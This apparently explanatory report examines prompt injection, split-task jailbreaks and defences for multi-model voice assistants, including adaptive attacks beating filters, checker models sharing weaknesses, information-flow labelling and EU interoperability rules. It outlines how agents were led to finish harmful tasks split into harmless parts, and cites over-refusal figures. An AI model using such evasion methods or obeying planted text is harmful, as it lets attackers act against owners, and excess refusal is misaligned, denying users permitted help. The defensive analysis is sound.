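An attacker may not need a second model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven AI agents 253 harmful office tasks, such as tampering with records or stealing data. Another model split each task into about six parts. The researchers gave the agent one part at a time and cleared the conversation after each. Six of the agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, they refused at least one part of only 6% to 17% of them. Their rate of full success rose from less than 3% to between 43% and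 68%.

The agents worked in a simulated office with databases and code repositories, so the rates do not carry over to a household assistant. The cause still applies, because a model that is handed a request sees only what the assistant sends. Sending little protects the owner's privacy. For example, ChatGPT cannot see what the user previously said to Siri. But sending little also hides earlier requests that might have revealed a harmful purpose.

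Brown and colleagues propose a defence that examines a user's requests over time and blocks the user if the requests are dangerous in combination. They mention a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, not how to build a bomb. A system that tracked such questions would be more likely to notice a pattern, although many innocent people ask similar questions.

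This defence works only for a company that sees all the requests. If the attacker splits them among three models from two companies, neither company sees them all. The assistant's maker might, since the requests pass through its router. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a slower attack that even the assistant's maker could miss. The attacker trains an open model on harmless answers from a safeguarded one, then uses only the open model.

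### Rules that change with the company

Data retention rules can prevent a company from tracking patterns across requests. When a Siri user who is signed out of ChatGPT asks it a question, OpenAI is not normally allowed to store the question, so it has no history to search for patterns. Apple's own servers have no such history either if, as the company says, they keep no personal data. Signing in to ChatGPT gives the device's owner less privacy but could allow OpenAI to notice a pattern.

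Age rules have a similar problem. A company can apply stricter rules to a teenager's account, but a model that receives a request without an account may have no indication that the user is a teenager. In a shared kitchen, a child may also be using a parent's account. An audio-language model might pick up signs of age in the child's voice that a transcript would lose, but voice is a poor basis for a safeguard because software can misjudge a speaker's age and an attacker can generate an adult voice. It would be safer for the assistant to send the age limit with each request and apply the strictest of the companies' rules.

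The models may also respond differently to someone in a crisis. Suppose a person tells one model that they feel hopeless, then asks another an apparently ordinary question about medicines. The first model may have reason to offer a helpline, but the second receives only the question. This is the split-task problem without an attacker. Passing on the whole conversation would help the second model detect the danger, but it would also send very private information to another company. The assistant could instead attach a warning to the conversation and stay with the same model until it had responded to the crisis.

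Speech could make such responses less reliable. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, some spoken jailbreaks about mental health worked on Qwen2.5-Omni although the typed versions failed. But the speakers were trying to obtain harmful material, so the tests are weak evidence of how the model would treat someone in distress.

Companies also take different amounts of time to fix a weakness. Google confirmed a fix for SafeBreach's notification attacks 89 days after the report, while Apple released its protections against RSAC's attack after 160 days. Only Apple's fix required users to install an update. Two cases are too few to say which company is faster.

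A model whose weights are public is even harder to repair. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove its safeguards much more easily than a closed model's, and attackers may use it to find weaknesses in similar closed models. AudioHijack did something close to this when recordings developed on public models also worked on commercial agents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers cannot monitor how people use copies of their models, but notes that running and modifying the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and skill. An ordinary household is therefore more likely to use a copy run by a company, which can add its own safeguards.

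Having several models can also help when one is faulty, because the assistant's maker can stop using it and send its requests to the others. An assistant with one model would have to stop working or keep running with the fault. In the earlier example, removing the model with the 20% attack success rate and dividing its share of requests in proportion between the other two would lower the average success rate from 4.7% to 3.0%. An attacker who chooses the weakest model would then succeed 5% of the time instead of 20%.

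### Can one model check another?

The best argument for several models is that one can check another's work. The attacker then has to fool both, and the chance of a harmful result is

*P*(harm) = *P*(first model complies) × *P*(checker misses it, given that the first complied)

If the first model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the checker misses 10% of the resulting answers, 2% of the requests succeed, which matches the household's best model. But a checker that misses 10% of harmful answers in general may miss many more of the answers to requests that got past the first model. If it missed half of them, 10% of the requests would succeed.

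Research on ordinary mistakes gives reason to expect some overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it often marked a wrong answer as correct because it had made the same mistake.

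Adding more checkers and taking a majority vote may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it. Both studies tested knowledge, though, whereas a safety checker can recognise a dangerous question without knowing the answer.

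VoiceShield, a checker of this kind, took only about 0.14 seconds to run. It was weakest against the attack that tried 20 voices and languages. A checker that reads the main model's answer instead of listening to the same recording might do better, because an unusual accent in the question would not affect the text of the answer.

Weaknesses shared between models can be useful for defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) builds on the observation that jailbreaks often carry over between large and small models. A small draft model can try the request first, and if its output is harmful, the assistant can block the request before the main model sees it. This catches only jailbreaks that also work on the small model, so the defence improves as the models share more weaknesses.

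An assistant could also require all three models to approve a request. With the compliance rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, a harmful request would then get through 0.02% of the time if the failures were independent, or 2% if they fully overlapped. Wrong refusals would also become more common. Feng and colleagues found that models without a defence refused 17.1% of harmless requests on average. If each of the three models refused at that rate, and the refusals were independent, the assistant would refuse 43% of harmless requests. It makes more sense to require agreement only for requests that could do serious harm.

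A checker also needs to see enough of the task. Kothamasu and colleagues showed their split tasks, one part at a time, to three models designed to detect harmful requests. The models labelled about 97% of the parts as harmless, and most of the parts were harmless on their own. To recognise the whole task, a checker would need the earlier parts, which means giving it more of the owner's conversation.

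The owner may not want a competitor's model to receive all of that. The example assistant could instead have its two models from the same company check each other, which might be only slightly less effective. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for differences such as accuracy. If the same is true of jailbreaks, most shared weaknesses would remain whichever company supplied the checker.

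## Defences outside the model

A language model that checks another model can share its weaknesses, so ordinary software can do some of the checking instead. It compares values and follows fixed rules, so persuasive text does not work on it. Such a check is deterministic, meaning it gives the same result every time, whatever the model has read or produced. Training, warnings and filters that rely on a model are probabilistic defences, which only make an attack less likely to succeed.

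The difference between a filter and a fixed rule matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses one planted instruction in fifty, and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends fifty different messages has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of getting at least one through. A rule that the door opens only after the owner taps a button on their phone does not weaken with repeated attempts.

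### Apple's safeguards

In its June 2026 developer session, Apple recommended starting with deterministic checks, because developers can audit them more easily, and adding probabilistic checks on top. It says it used some of these measures when designing Siri AI.

Developers can remove private data before the model sees it. If an app's record of past orders includes a home address, software can replace the address with a placeholder, so no planted instruction can make the model reveal it. This works best for data in a known place, such as an address field. Finding a private detail in the middle of a message is partly guesswork, and the assistant may need that detail to do its job. In Apple's framework, the replacement lasts for only one call to the model, so the model sees the original text at the next call unless the developer replaces it again. The markers that developers put around untrusted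 content also last for only one call.

Developers get more control from a function that runs before every tool call. If the function reports an error, the tool doesn't run. Apple's example is an app that asks the user to confirm before it orders tea. The sample code checks for the tea-ordering tool by name and lets all others run, so a developer who later adds a riskier tool has to remember to add it to the check. Refusing every tool that is not on an approved list would be safer.

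That function is for apps that run their own AI agent. When Siri uses an app through App Intents, Apple's system decides when to ask the user for confirmation, using its own risk ratings. These ratings are internal to Apple, so it is hard for outsiders to predict when Siri will ask. A labelled timer, for example, might need confirmation in one situation and not in another. Developers can also configure confirmations for certain situations, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on its developer forum.

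For standard types of action, Apple also sets a minimum rule for when the user must first unlock the device. Developers can make the rule stricter, but an app that weakens it will not build. The rule does little against the plumber's message, because the owner may well have unlocked the phone before asking to hear it.

Apple calls solving indirect prompt injection "an active research area". It advises working out how exposed an app is and then reducing the risk.

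### Filters against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their programs repeatedly wrote an attack, tried it, kept what worked and revised it. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

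The tested defences included the markers that Apple recommends. With markers in place, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the user's request after the outside text, a defence similar to Google's reminders to Gemini, did no better. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against a model trained to resist injections from 2% to 96%. PIGuard did best of the four detectors tested, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

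Unlike a plumber, these attackers could use as much computing power as they wanted and could see how suspicious the detectors rated each attempt. Some of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks rather than planted instructions.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary attacker, who learns only whether an attack worked and gets six rounds to improve it. It used AgentDojo, a common test in which an AI agent does tasks such as banking or booking travel while the data it reads contains attack text. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

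| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, partly by a model's judgement | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Filters look more effective when they protect a stronger model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a low success rate there is little evidence that a defence works.

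Vague requests were riskier than precise ones. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The rates for the two more precise kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. An attacker who can add an item to the list doesn't need to write anything a filter would recognise as an instruction. People speaking to an assistant rarely spell out every detail, so many of their requests probably also leave some choices to outside content.

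Prompt injection still succeeds against better models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some tasks seem to resist repeated attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to the strongest automated attackers.

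Google's layered defence for Gemini combines probabilistic protections, such as classifiers and reminders, with a fixed rule that limits which tools can follow one another. Nasr and colleagues got past Google's Model Armor detector more than 90% of the time, but they did not test the classifiers that protect the Gemini assistant. SafeBreach and Miggo did get past the assistant's defences, even after Google had strengthened them. Retraining the classifiers on each new attack should make the next one harder to find, but it does not measure how many attacks remain.

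*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences by hiding secrets in a model's input and having an automated attacker try to extract them, adapting its attempts as it went. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary software checked the model's answer before the user saw it. The task suited such a check because the developers presumably knew which secrets to look for. A voice assistant's software cannot recognise a malicious request to open the door so easily, because legitimate requests look the same.

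### Labels that follow the text

The software can tell them apart using inherited labels like those described earlier for hand-offs between models. Information-flow control combines such labels with fixed rules about how the software may use labelled data. For an assistant, the main rule is that it may not use text from an outsider to choose an action or a recipient.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses two labels. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If a summary draws on a message and a calendar, only people allowed to read both may read the summary:

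readers(summary) = readers(message) ∩ readers(calendar)

If the owner and the plumber may read the message, but only the owner and her partner may read the calendar, the assistant is not allowed to send the summary to the plumber.

Strict labelling can quickly make an assistant useless, since one outside message causes all of the model's later output to be labelled untrusted. FIDES avoids some of this by storing outside text in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the task depends on the contents, a separate model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer false but has little room to add an instruction.

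CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading in a similar way. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to send Bob a message at an address that appears in a chat. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to fetch the chat, extract Bob's address and send the message. A second model, which has no tools, reads the chat and extracts the address. Because the plan already exists, nothing in the chat can add a step to it.

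The separation alone stops an attacker from changing the action but not its details, so someone in the chat could still replace Bob's address with their own. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and software checks this record before each tool call. A rule can block the message if the address came from an untrusted source.

### The plumber's message with a label

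The example assistant could have lost the warning on the plumber's message when one model summarised it for another. This hand-off works differently if software keeps the labels. Suppose the message falsely claims that the owner has agreed to leave the door unlocked all afternoon, and she asks only to hear it. As before, a label of 1 means untrusted and 0 means trusted.

1. The software stores the owner's request with label 0. The plan has one step, which is to read out the plumber's latest message.
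2. The software fetches the message and gives it label 1.
3. A model without tools summarises the message, and the summary inherits label 1.
4. The owner asks a harder question about the repair, so the assistant hands the conversation to the competitor's model. It sends the summary along and keeps the labels itself.
5. The competitor's model takes the false claim as fact and asks to unlock the door. It has read text with label 1, so the software gives its request label 1 too. The lock requires 0, and the door stays shut.

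The competitor's model doesn't have to understand or preserve the labels, so the two companies don't need to agree on them, as long as that model can reach the lock only through the assistant's software.

The owner's original request is harder, because she asked the assistant to let the plumber in if he had arrived. Unlocking the door is now part of her plan, but his message decides whether it happens. A system that labels only the details of the tool call would find nothing wrong, since the owner herself chose the door. Narisetty and colleagues describe this kind of influence, in which data affects a decision without appearing in the result, as a classic difficulty for information-flow control. A stricter system labels the condition as well:

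*u*(unlock) = max( *u*(plan), *u*(condition) ) = max(0, 1) = 1

This blocks the action the owner asked for. The sensible response is to ask her, because a message from the plumber's number does not prove that he is at the door.

Software can make sure that the plan includes the question. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with a program that examines every path through a plan before any tool runs. In their notation, the household's rule would be

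Always( unlock(door) ⇒ confirmed(owner, door) )

If some path opens the door without a confirmation, the program returns that path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. This keeps the assistant from getting stuck halfway through a task. The program simplifies loops in the plan, so it may reject some safe plans.

### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

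Other tests found that CaMeL lost more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with the defence it introduces, also called SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers adapted CaMeL to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it lost the most tasks on four of their five models. The 77% came from tests with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a weaker model might well write worse plans.

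With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on OpenAI's o1, because hiding outside text in variables left more actions available. Without the rules, practical attacks worked again, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. The extra machinery also lowered performance by 6.3% in that setting.

Delay is a particular problem for speech, because a pause that nobody minds in an email tool can feel like a fault in a conversation. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that existing ways of tracking labels add a lot of running time, which limits their use in agents that must respond quickly.

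The overhead also depends on how the assistant reaches its apps. An agent that operates a computer through the screen has to plan for many more situations than one that calls a few defined functions. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for computer use contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo tasks. App Intents should therefore suit this kind of planning better than tapping through an app's screens.

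Labels also spread. Once the competitor's model has read the plumber's message, a later request to turn down the heating may carry label 1 too, if the model still has the message in its input. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with groups of agents that kept every label they encountered. They measured the harm as

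loss = (tool calls with a restrictive label) / (all tool calls)

When all messages between five agents passed through a central one, the loss was about 5 percentage points higher than when the agents could contact each other directly. This is a reason against having a main model relay everything. However, direct contact creates more links to monitor, since *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

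Gregory and colleagues found that giving all the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss. A household assistant could do something similar by denying the model that reads messages access to the lock. The study did not run any language models, and it counted every labelled call as a loss, even though a real assistant could ask the owner about some of them. They conclude that good design slows the spread of labels but cannot stop it, so these systems also need safe ways to remove labels. Asking the owner to confirm a call is one way to do this.

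### Who counts as the user

Every labelling system has to trust some input, and these systems trust the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the label is wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text. Mislabelling is much easier with a microphone. If the assistant labels everything it hears as the owner's, then commands from a television, a cloned voice, or the foreign-language audio that Liu and colleagues played while the owner was talking all get the owner's authority and pass every later check. Voice recognition can help choose the label, but it is probabilistic, so the fixed rules then depend on a label that may be wrong.

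Shared recordings are a simpler case. The assistant can identify a voice note as coming from someone else and label it untrusted without detecting any tampering. If the software then blocked every request to email the owner's calendar to a stranger once a model had processed the note, AudioHijack could not use that model to send it. The attack could still make the model misreport what the note contains. This rule has not been tested against AudioHijack.

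Fixed rules can also be too broad. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits on what one agent can delegate to another. Of the remaining failures, 14 (78%) involved the same type of action as the user's task. If the owner asks the assistant to send an email, a rule that allows sending emails allows the attacker's email as well as hers. The rule also has to restrict the recipient and, for some tasks, the content.

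Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most of these systems only against fixed attacks, which is why the broken filters had scored well. They tried an adapted attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent had cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but this was a single handmade attack on a small model. In a harder test by Ma and colleagues, the best adapted attack on Progent succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat systems that track the flow of information, such as CaMeL, provided that the rules are correct. Attackers would then have to look for a missing rule or a wrong label.

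### Questions an owner can answer

A voice assistant's own software should write the confirmation question from the tool call. If the model calls the tool that unlocks the front door, the software can ask "Unlock the front door?" without using any of the model's wording. Before sending a message, it should name the recipient and read out the text. It should also ask the question on its own, in the owner's language, and accept only an answer given after it. The attack on Gemini that hid one question behind another depended on planted text controlling what the assistant asked.

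If an assistant asks its owner to confirm every message, the owner may start approving requests out of habit and miss a harmful one. Costa and colleagues warn of this "confirmation fatigue". Labels can reduce the number of questions. If the owner says "Text Anna that I'm running late", both the recipient and the message come from the owner, so the assistant can send it immediately. If the phone number comes from a stranger's email, the assistant should ask first.

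Labels could also help when there is no action to confirm, such as when planted text makes the assistant announce a message that nobody sent. The speech software could use a different voice for anything with label 1, or say who sent it. Listeners would then know the words came from outside, but they might still believe them.

For the most serious actions, the assistant can require approval on a second device, as HomePod sometimes does with the owner's iPhone. The phone can show the action and ask for a face or fingerprint. This stops attacks that use hidden sounds or cloned voices, and the owner can read the question instead of trying to hear it over noise. The check affects only a few actions, whereas the audio filters described earlier have to refuse many harmless requests to stop a useful share of attacks.

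Requiring a second device has drawbacks. The owner in the example has wet hands, and her phone may be upstairs. A guest or a child may have no registered phone. If the assistant runs on the phone, the second device has to be something else, such as a watch or a keypad by the door. The extra step is reasonable for opening a lock or spending money, but not for setting a timer.

### Limits by app

Owners can also limit what the assistant can read. BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* describes Excluded Apps, a setting Apple added in iOS 27.2 in October 2026. The owner chooses apps from a list, and Siri can no longer use data from those apps. This limit is deterministic because an instruction in a message cannot affect a model that never receives the message.

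Excluding an app also limits what the assistant can do. Siri may be unable to draft an email or send a WhatsApp message with an excluded app, or to answer questions about what the app shows on the screen. The app can also disappear from search and suggestions. In the example household, excluding the messaging app would remove one of the five sources and one of the twelve actions. With three models, this cuts the direct paths from 180 to 4 × 11 × 3 = 132, or by 27%. The plumber could no longer use a text message to give Siri an instruction, but the owner could not have his messages read out while she cooks. She would lose less with a setting that let Siri read messages only on request, or one that let it read them but not open the door in the same conversation.

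Apple is changing what other companies' AI agents can access on the Mac. According to Mynavi News, Apple warned on 2 October 2026 that some apps were using powerful permissions in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it. On 16 November, it announced new controls in the second beta of macOS 27.3.

Before macOS 27.3, a single permission let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. Apple has split it into one permission for assistive technology and another for apps that automate tasks in other apps. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* explains that an owner can now let an agent use Mail but not Messages, or require it to ask each time. Apple also encourages owners to give access to particular folders instead of the whole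 disk. The article adds that these controls do not eliminate prompt injection. An agent allowed to use Mail can still follow a malicious instruction in an email, but it can do less damage.

Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that some people testing the new controls have complained about an indicator that appears in the menu bar whenever one app controls another. Users cannot dismiss it, even for a window manager they approved long ago. If it is visible most of the day, people may stop noticing it, which is the same problem that too many confirmations cause. The new limits also apply only to new permission requests, so an AI app that already has full disk access keeps it until the owner changes the setting.

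## Who may connect to the assistant, and who answers for it

The new Mac controls let owners decide how much of their computer an AI agent can access. On phones in the European Union, access also depends on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires Apple and Google to let competing assistants use the same parts of the phone as their own. Apple has withheld its new assistant from European iPhones because of this rule, while Google is under a binding order with deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

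### The rule and its exception

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use, free of charge, the same operating system features that its own services use. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, gatekeepers may protect the integrity of the system, but only with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate". Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

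The Commission has designated Apple's iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, which probably explains why Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset but not on an iPhone or iPad. They can't use it on an Apple Watch either, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI.

### Why European iPhones lack Siri AI

In a June statement titled *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple says regulators want it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", including the power to read and send messages, buy things and open files without the user's continuing control. Apple instead proposed a Trusted System Agent, software that would give a rival assistant the same capabilities as Siri AI without direct access to sensitive data. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the agent over 18 months. It says the Commission rejected this plan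 and all its others.

The Commission denies that the DMA stopped the launch. It says Apple made no concrete proposal for complying and instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. On security, PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that Apple itself was "unable to develop interoperability solutions that meet essential EU privacy and security standards". He also said an exemption would deny other AI agents an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users, according to Geo.tv's *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026).

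The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Siri AI had launched at once and its rivals had waited up to 18 months for the same access, Apple would have had an exemption for that time, whatever came afterwards. That objection concerns only the timetable. Outsiders have little information for judging the intermediary itself, which Apple's statement describes in one sentence. Biehler (2026) asked the Commission for its correspondence with Apple and its internal assessments of the proposal in a public request for documents, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*. The Commission extended its deadline and then refused the request.

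Apple and the European Commission kept talking. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a video call on 30 June between Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. In early November there was still no agreement or launch date, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* ("Siri AI opened to all developers"), an article on the German site iphone-ticker. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reports a second-hand remark that the mood is more optimistic than this suggests, but its prediction of a launch in spring 2027 is a guess.

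The iphone-ticker article also points out that Apple's November preview lets developers offer more of their apps' functions to Siri AI, but doesn't give rival assistants access to those functions on an iPhone, which is the access in dispute.

### What Google has to open

The European Commission has gone further with Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. On 16 July 2026, it ordered Google to open 11 features to competing AI services. Google may require certification for five of them because they are sensitive, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The table groups the 11 features by what they let a rival assistant do.

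| What the rival assistant can do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|
| Start when the user says its wake word or holds the home button | No |
| Receive live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Search the data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Offer suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Use functions that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
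| Operate apps through their screens, as a person would | Yes |
| Change system settings | Yes |
| Use AI models on the phone and run in the background | No |

Users must be able to give or refuse consent for every feature. Google has to publish its final conditions for certification by 1 May 2027 and decide on each application within four weeks. Most of the features must be available by 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

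The second row is surprising because a live microphone picks up private conversations, and attackers can also use it to send hidden commands. Requiring certification for actions limits what such a command could do through an uncertified assistant, but not what that assistant could record and send to its own servers. For protection against that, users have to rely on the consent screen and privacy law.

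Apple (2026) had raised this issue in its response to the draft measures, where it listed three sources of risk: accidental or unauthorised recording, access to data, and actions in apps and the system. Apple is not neutral, since the Commission could later apply similar rules to the iPhone. Even so, the five features that need certification all concern the second and third risks, which leaves accidental or unauthorised recording without that protection.

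The certification scheme was a late addition. The April draft, described in the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), promised all apps equal access without more cumbersome settings. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticises the change because Google, or a certifier that Google approves, will decide which of Google's competitors qualify. One possible condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". According to the analysis, nobody can test this the way they could test whether a software interface works.

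The same analysis finds a conflict with an earlier decision about Apple. In that March 2025 decision, on connected devices such as headphones and watches, the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper may not choose who benefits from Article 6(7). It also held that lawmakers had considered security and data protection as reasons for refusing access but had accepted only system integrity.

When Apple published its complaint on 8 June, the 2025 decision was the best guide to how the Commission would treat the company, so Apple had some reason to fear having to admit rivals without adequate protections. Five weeks later, the Commission accepted extra conditions for Google, which gives Apple a good argument for similar ones. But the order binds only Google, so Apple can't be certain of getting them.

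### Is every assistant another way in?

Apple's case is stronger than its commercial interest might suggest. Any assistant with deep access to a phone can mistakenly follow instructions in text written by outsiders. In *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026), security researcher Natalie Shapira says that autonomous agents "significantly expand the attack surface for prompt injection". Each new assistant also adds a company that may hold the owner's data and a supplier that has to fix its own faults. Apple has been wary of its own assistant too. The Next Web reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, called Siri AI's agent-like abilities "experimental".

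A rival assistant can also add more risk than another model behind the same assistant. In the example household, an attacker's message fools the assistant's models 20% of the time on average, and one check lets through 1% of the resulting tool calls, so the attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time. Suppose the owner installs a rival assistant that is just as easy to fool, and both read the plumber's message. If the rival can reach the lock without passing the check, and the two fail independently, the attacker's chance becomes

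1 − (0.998 × 0.80) = 20.2%

If the rival's tool calls have to pass the same check, and its errors are also independent, the chance is

1 − 0.998² = 0.4%

The second assistant doubles the risk in one case and multiplies it by about a hundred in the other. The route its requests take matters most, and the platform can control that route without excluding anyone.

The best argument for the Commission's position is that a platform can apply the same technical conditions to every assistant, including its own. Keeping rivals out would not have prevented any of the attacks on Gemini, which was the platform's own assistant and already had deep access. It also harms competition. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, argues that access to wake words, personal context and app functions determines whether an assistant can work effectively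 on Android at all. A company that keeps these for itself can win customers even if a rival's assistant is better or safer.

The Commission's argument is weaker where it relies on consent. An owner who lets an assistant read her messages has not agreed to whatever a stranger writes in one. The attacks on Gemini even turned a spoken "yes" into false consent for opening a window. The Commission also suggests that users can choose assistants with better privacy and security, but few could tell which assistant is harder to hijack, since companies rarely publish attack success rates.

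Passing a certification test against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts. A provider can also change the model on its server after passing, and Amazon's review of Alexa skills had the same weakness. Google could require new tests after major changes and publish the success rates of adaptive attacks, which would also partly answer the complaint that "hardened" is too vague to check.

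Putting the conditions on actions would be better still. Every assistant would send its requests through the phone's software, which would check them and write any confirmation question itself. This is practical when an assistant calls a function that an app offers, because the request names the action and its details. It is much harder when the assistant operates an app through its screen, because the phone's software receives only a tap at a certain point and has to work out whether that tap sends money or closes a window. The Android decision puts both methods in the same restricted group, but screen control needs stricter limits.

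Apple's Trusted System Agent sounds like such a shared check. Apple could meet the security need and treat its rivals equally if Siri AI also had to go through it. If only the rivals did, they might be slower or less capable, and the Commission would have reason to object. The order to Google requires access that is "equally effective" and adds no unnecessary friction for users. Apple's unreleased system for passing Siri requests to other companies' models suggests that Apple accepts outside AI when it controls the connection. The Next Web points out that Apple would have had difficulty explaining why it was announcing this system while warning regulators about third-party access.

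None of this requires giving Siri AI an 18-month head start. Building a safe intermediary may well take that long, but Apple could wait and launch everything together, as it is in effect doing on European iPhones now.

### When several companies share a failure

Suppose one company makes the owner's phone and its assistant, a second makes the model the assistant uses, and a third makes the lock's app. The plumber's message misleads the model, and the front door opens. Each party sees a different part of what happened.

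| Party | What it can see | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Phone maker | The tool call and whether the owner confirmed it | The check before the action, and the model's access to apps |
| Model provider | The text the model received and its response, if the provider keeps them | The model and its filters |
| App maker | A valid command to unlock the door | The app's own rules for unlocking |
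| Owner | An open door, and perhaps a notification | Which apps and assistants are connected |

The app maker can't easily notice the failure, because the command looks like any other. Privacy rules may have required the model provider to delete the evidence that would explain it, and Apple says its own servers keep none. These protections are normally good, but they can leave an investigator knowing that a door was unlocked without any record of why.

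The volume of requests makes planted actions harder to spot. Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, said in November that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Observer. That figure covers all Siri requests, including simple ones. If one request in ten million led to an action that an attacker had planted, there would be more than 250 such actions a day among billions of genuine ones.

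Outside researchers have found most of the known failures, including the attacks on Gemini. Observer reports that they also found a leak in Muse, Meta's personal agent, whose shared links could reveal private details. Meta responded by switching off link sharing, which was simple because it controlled the whole product. Microsoft, however, left protection against AudioHijack to developers, who can't retrain a model they rent.

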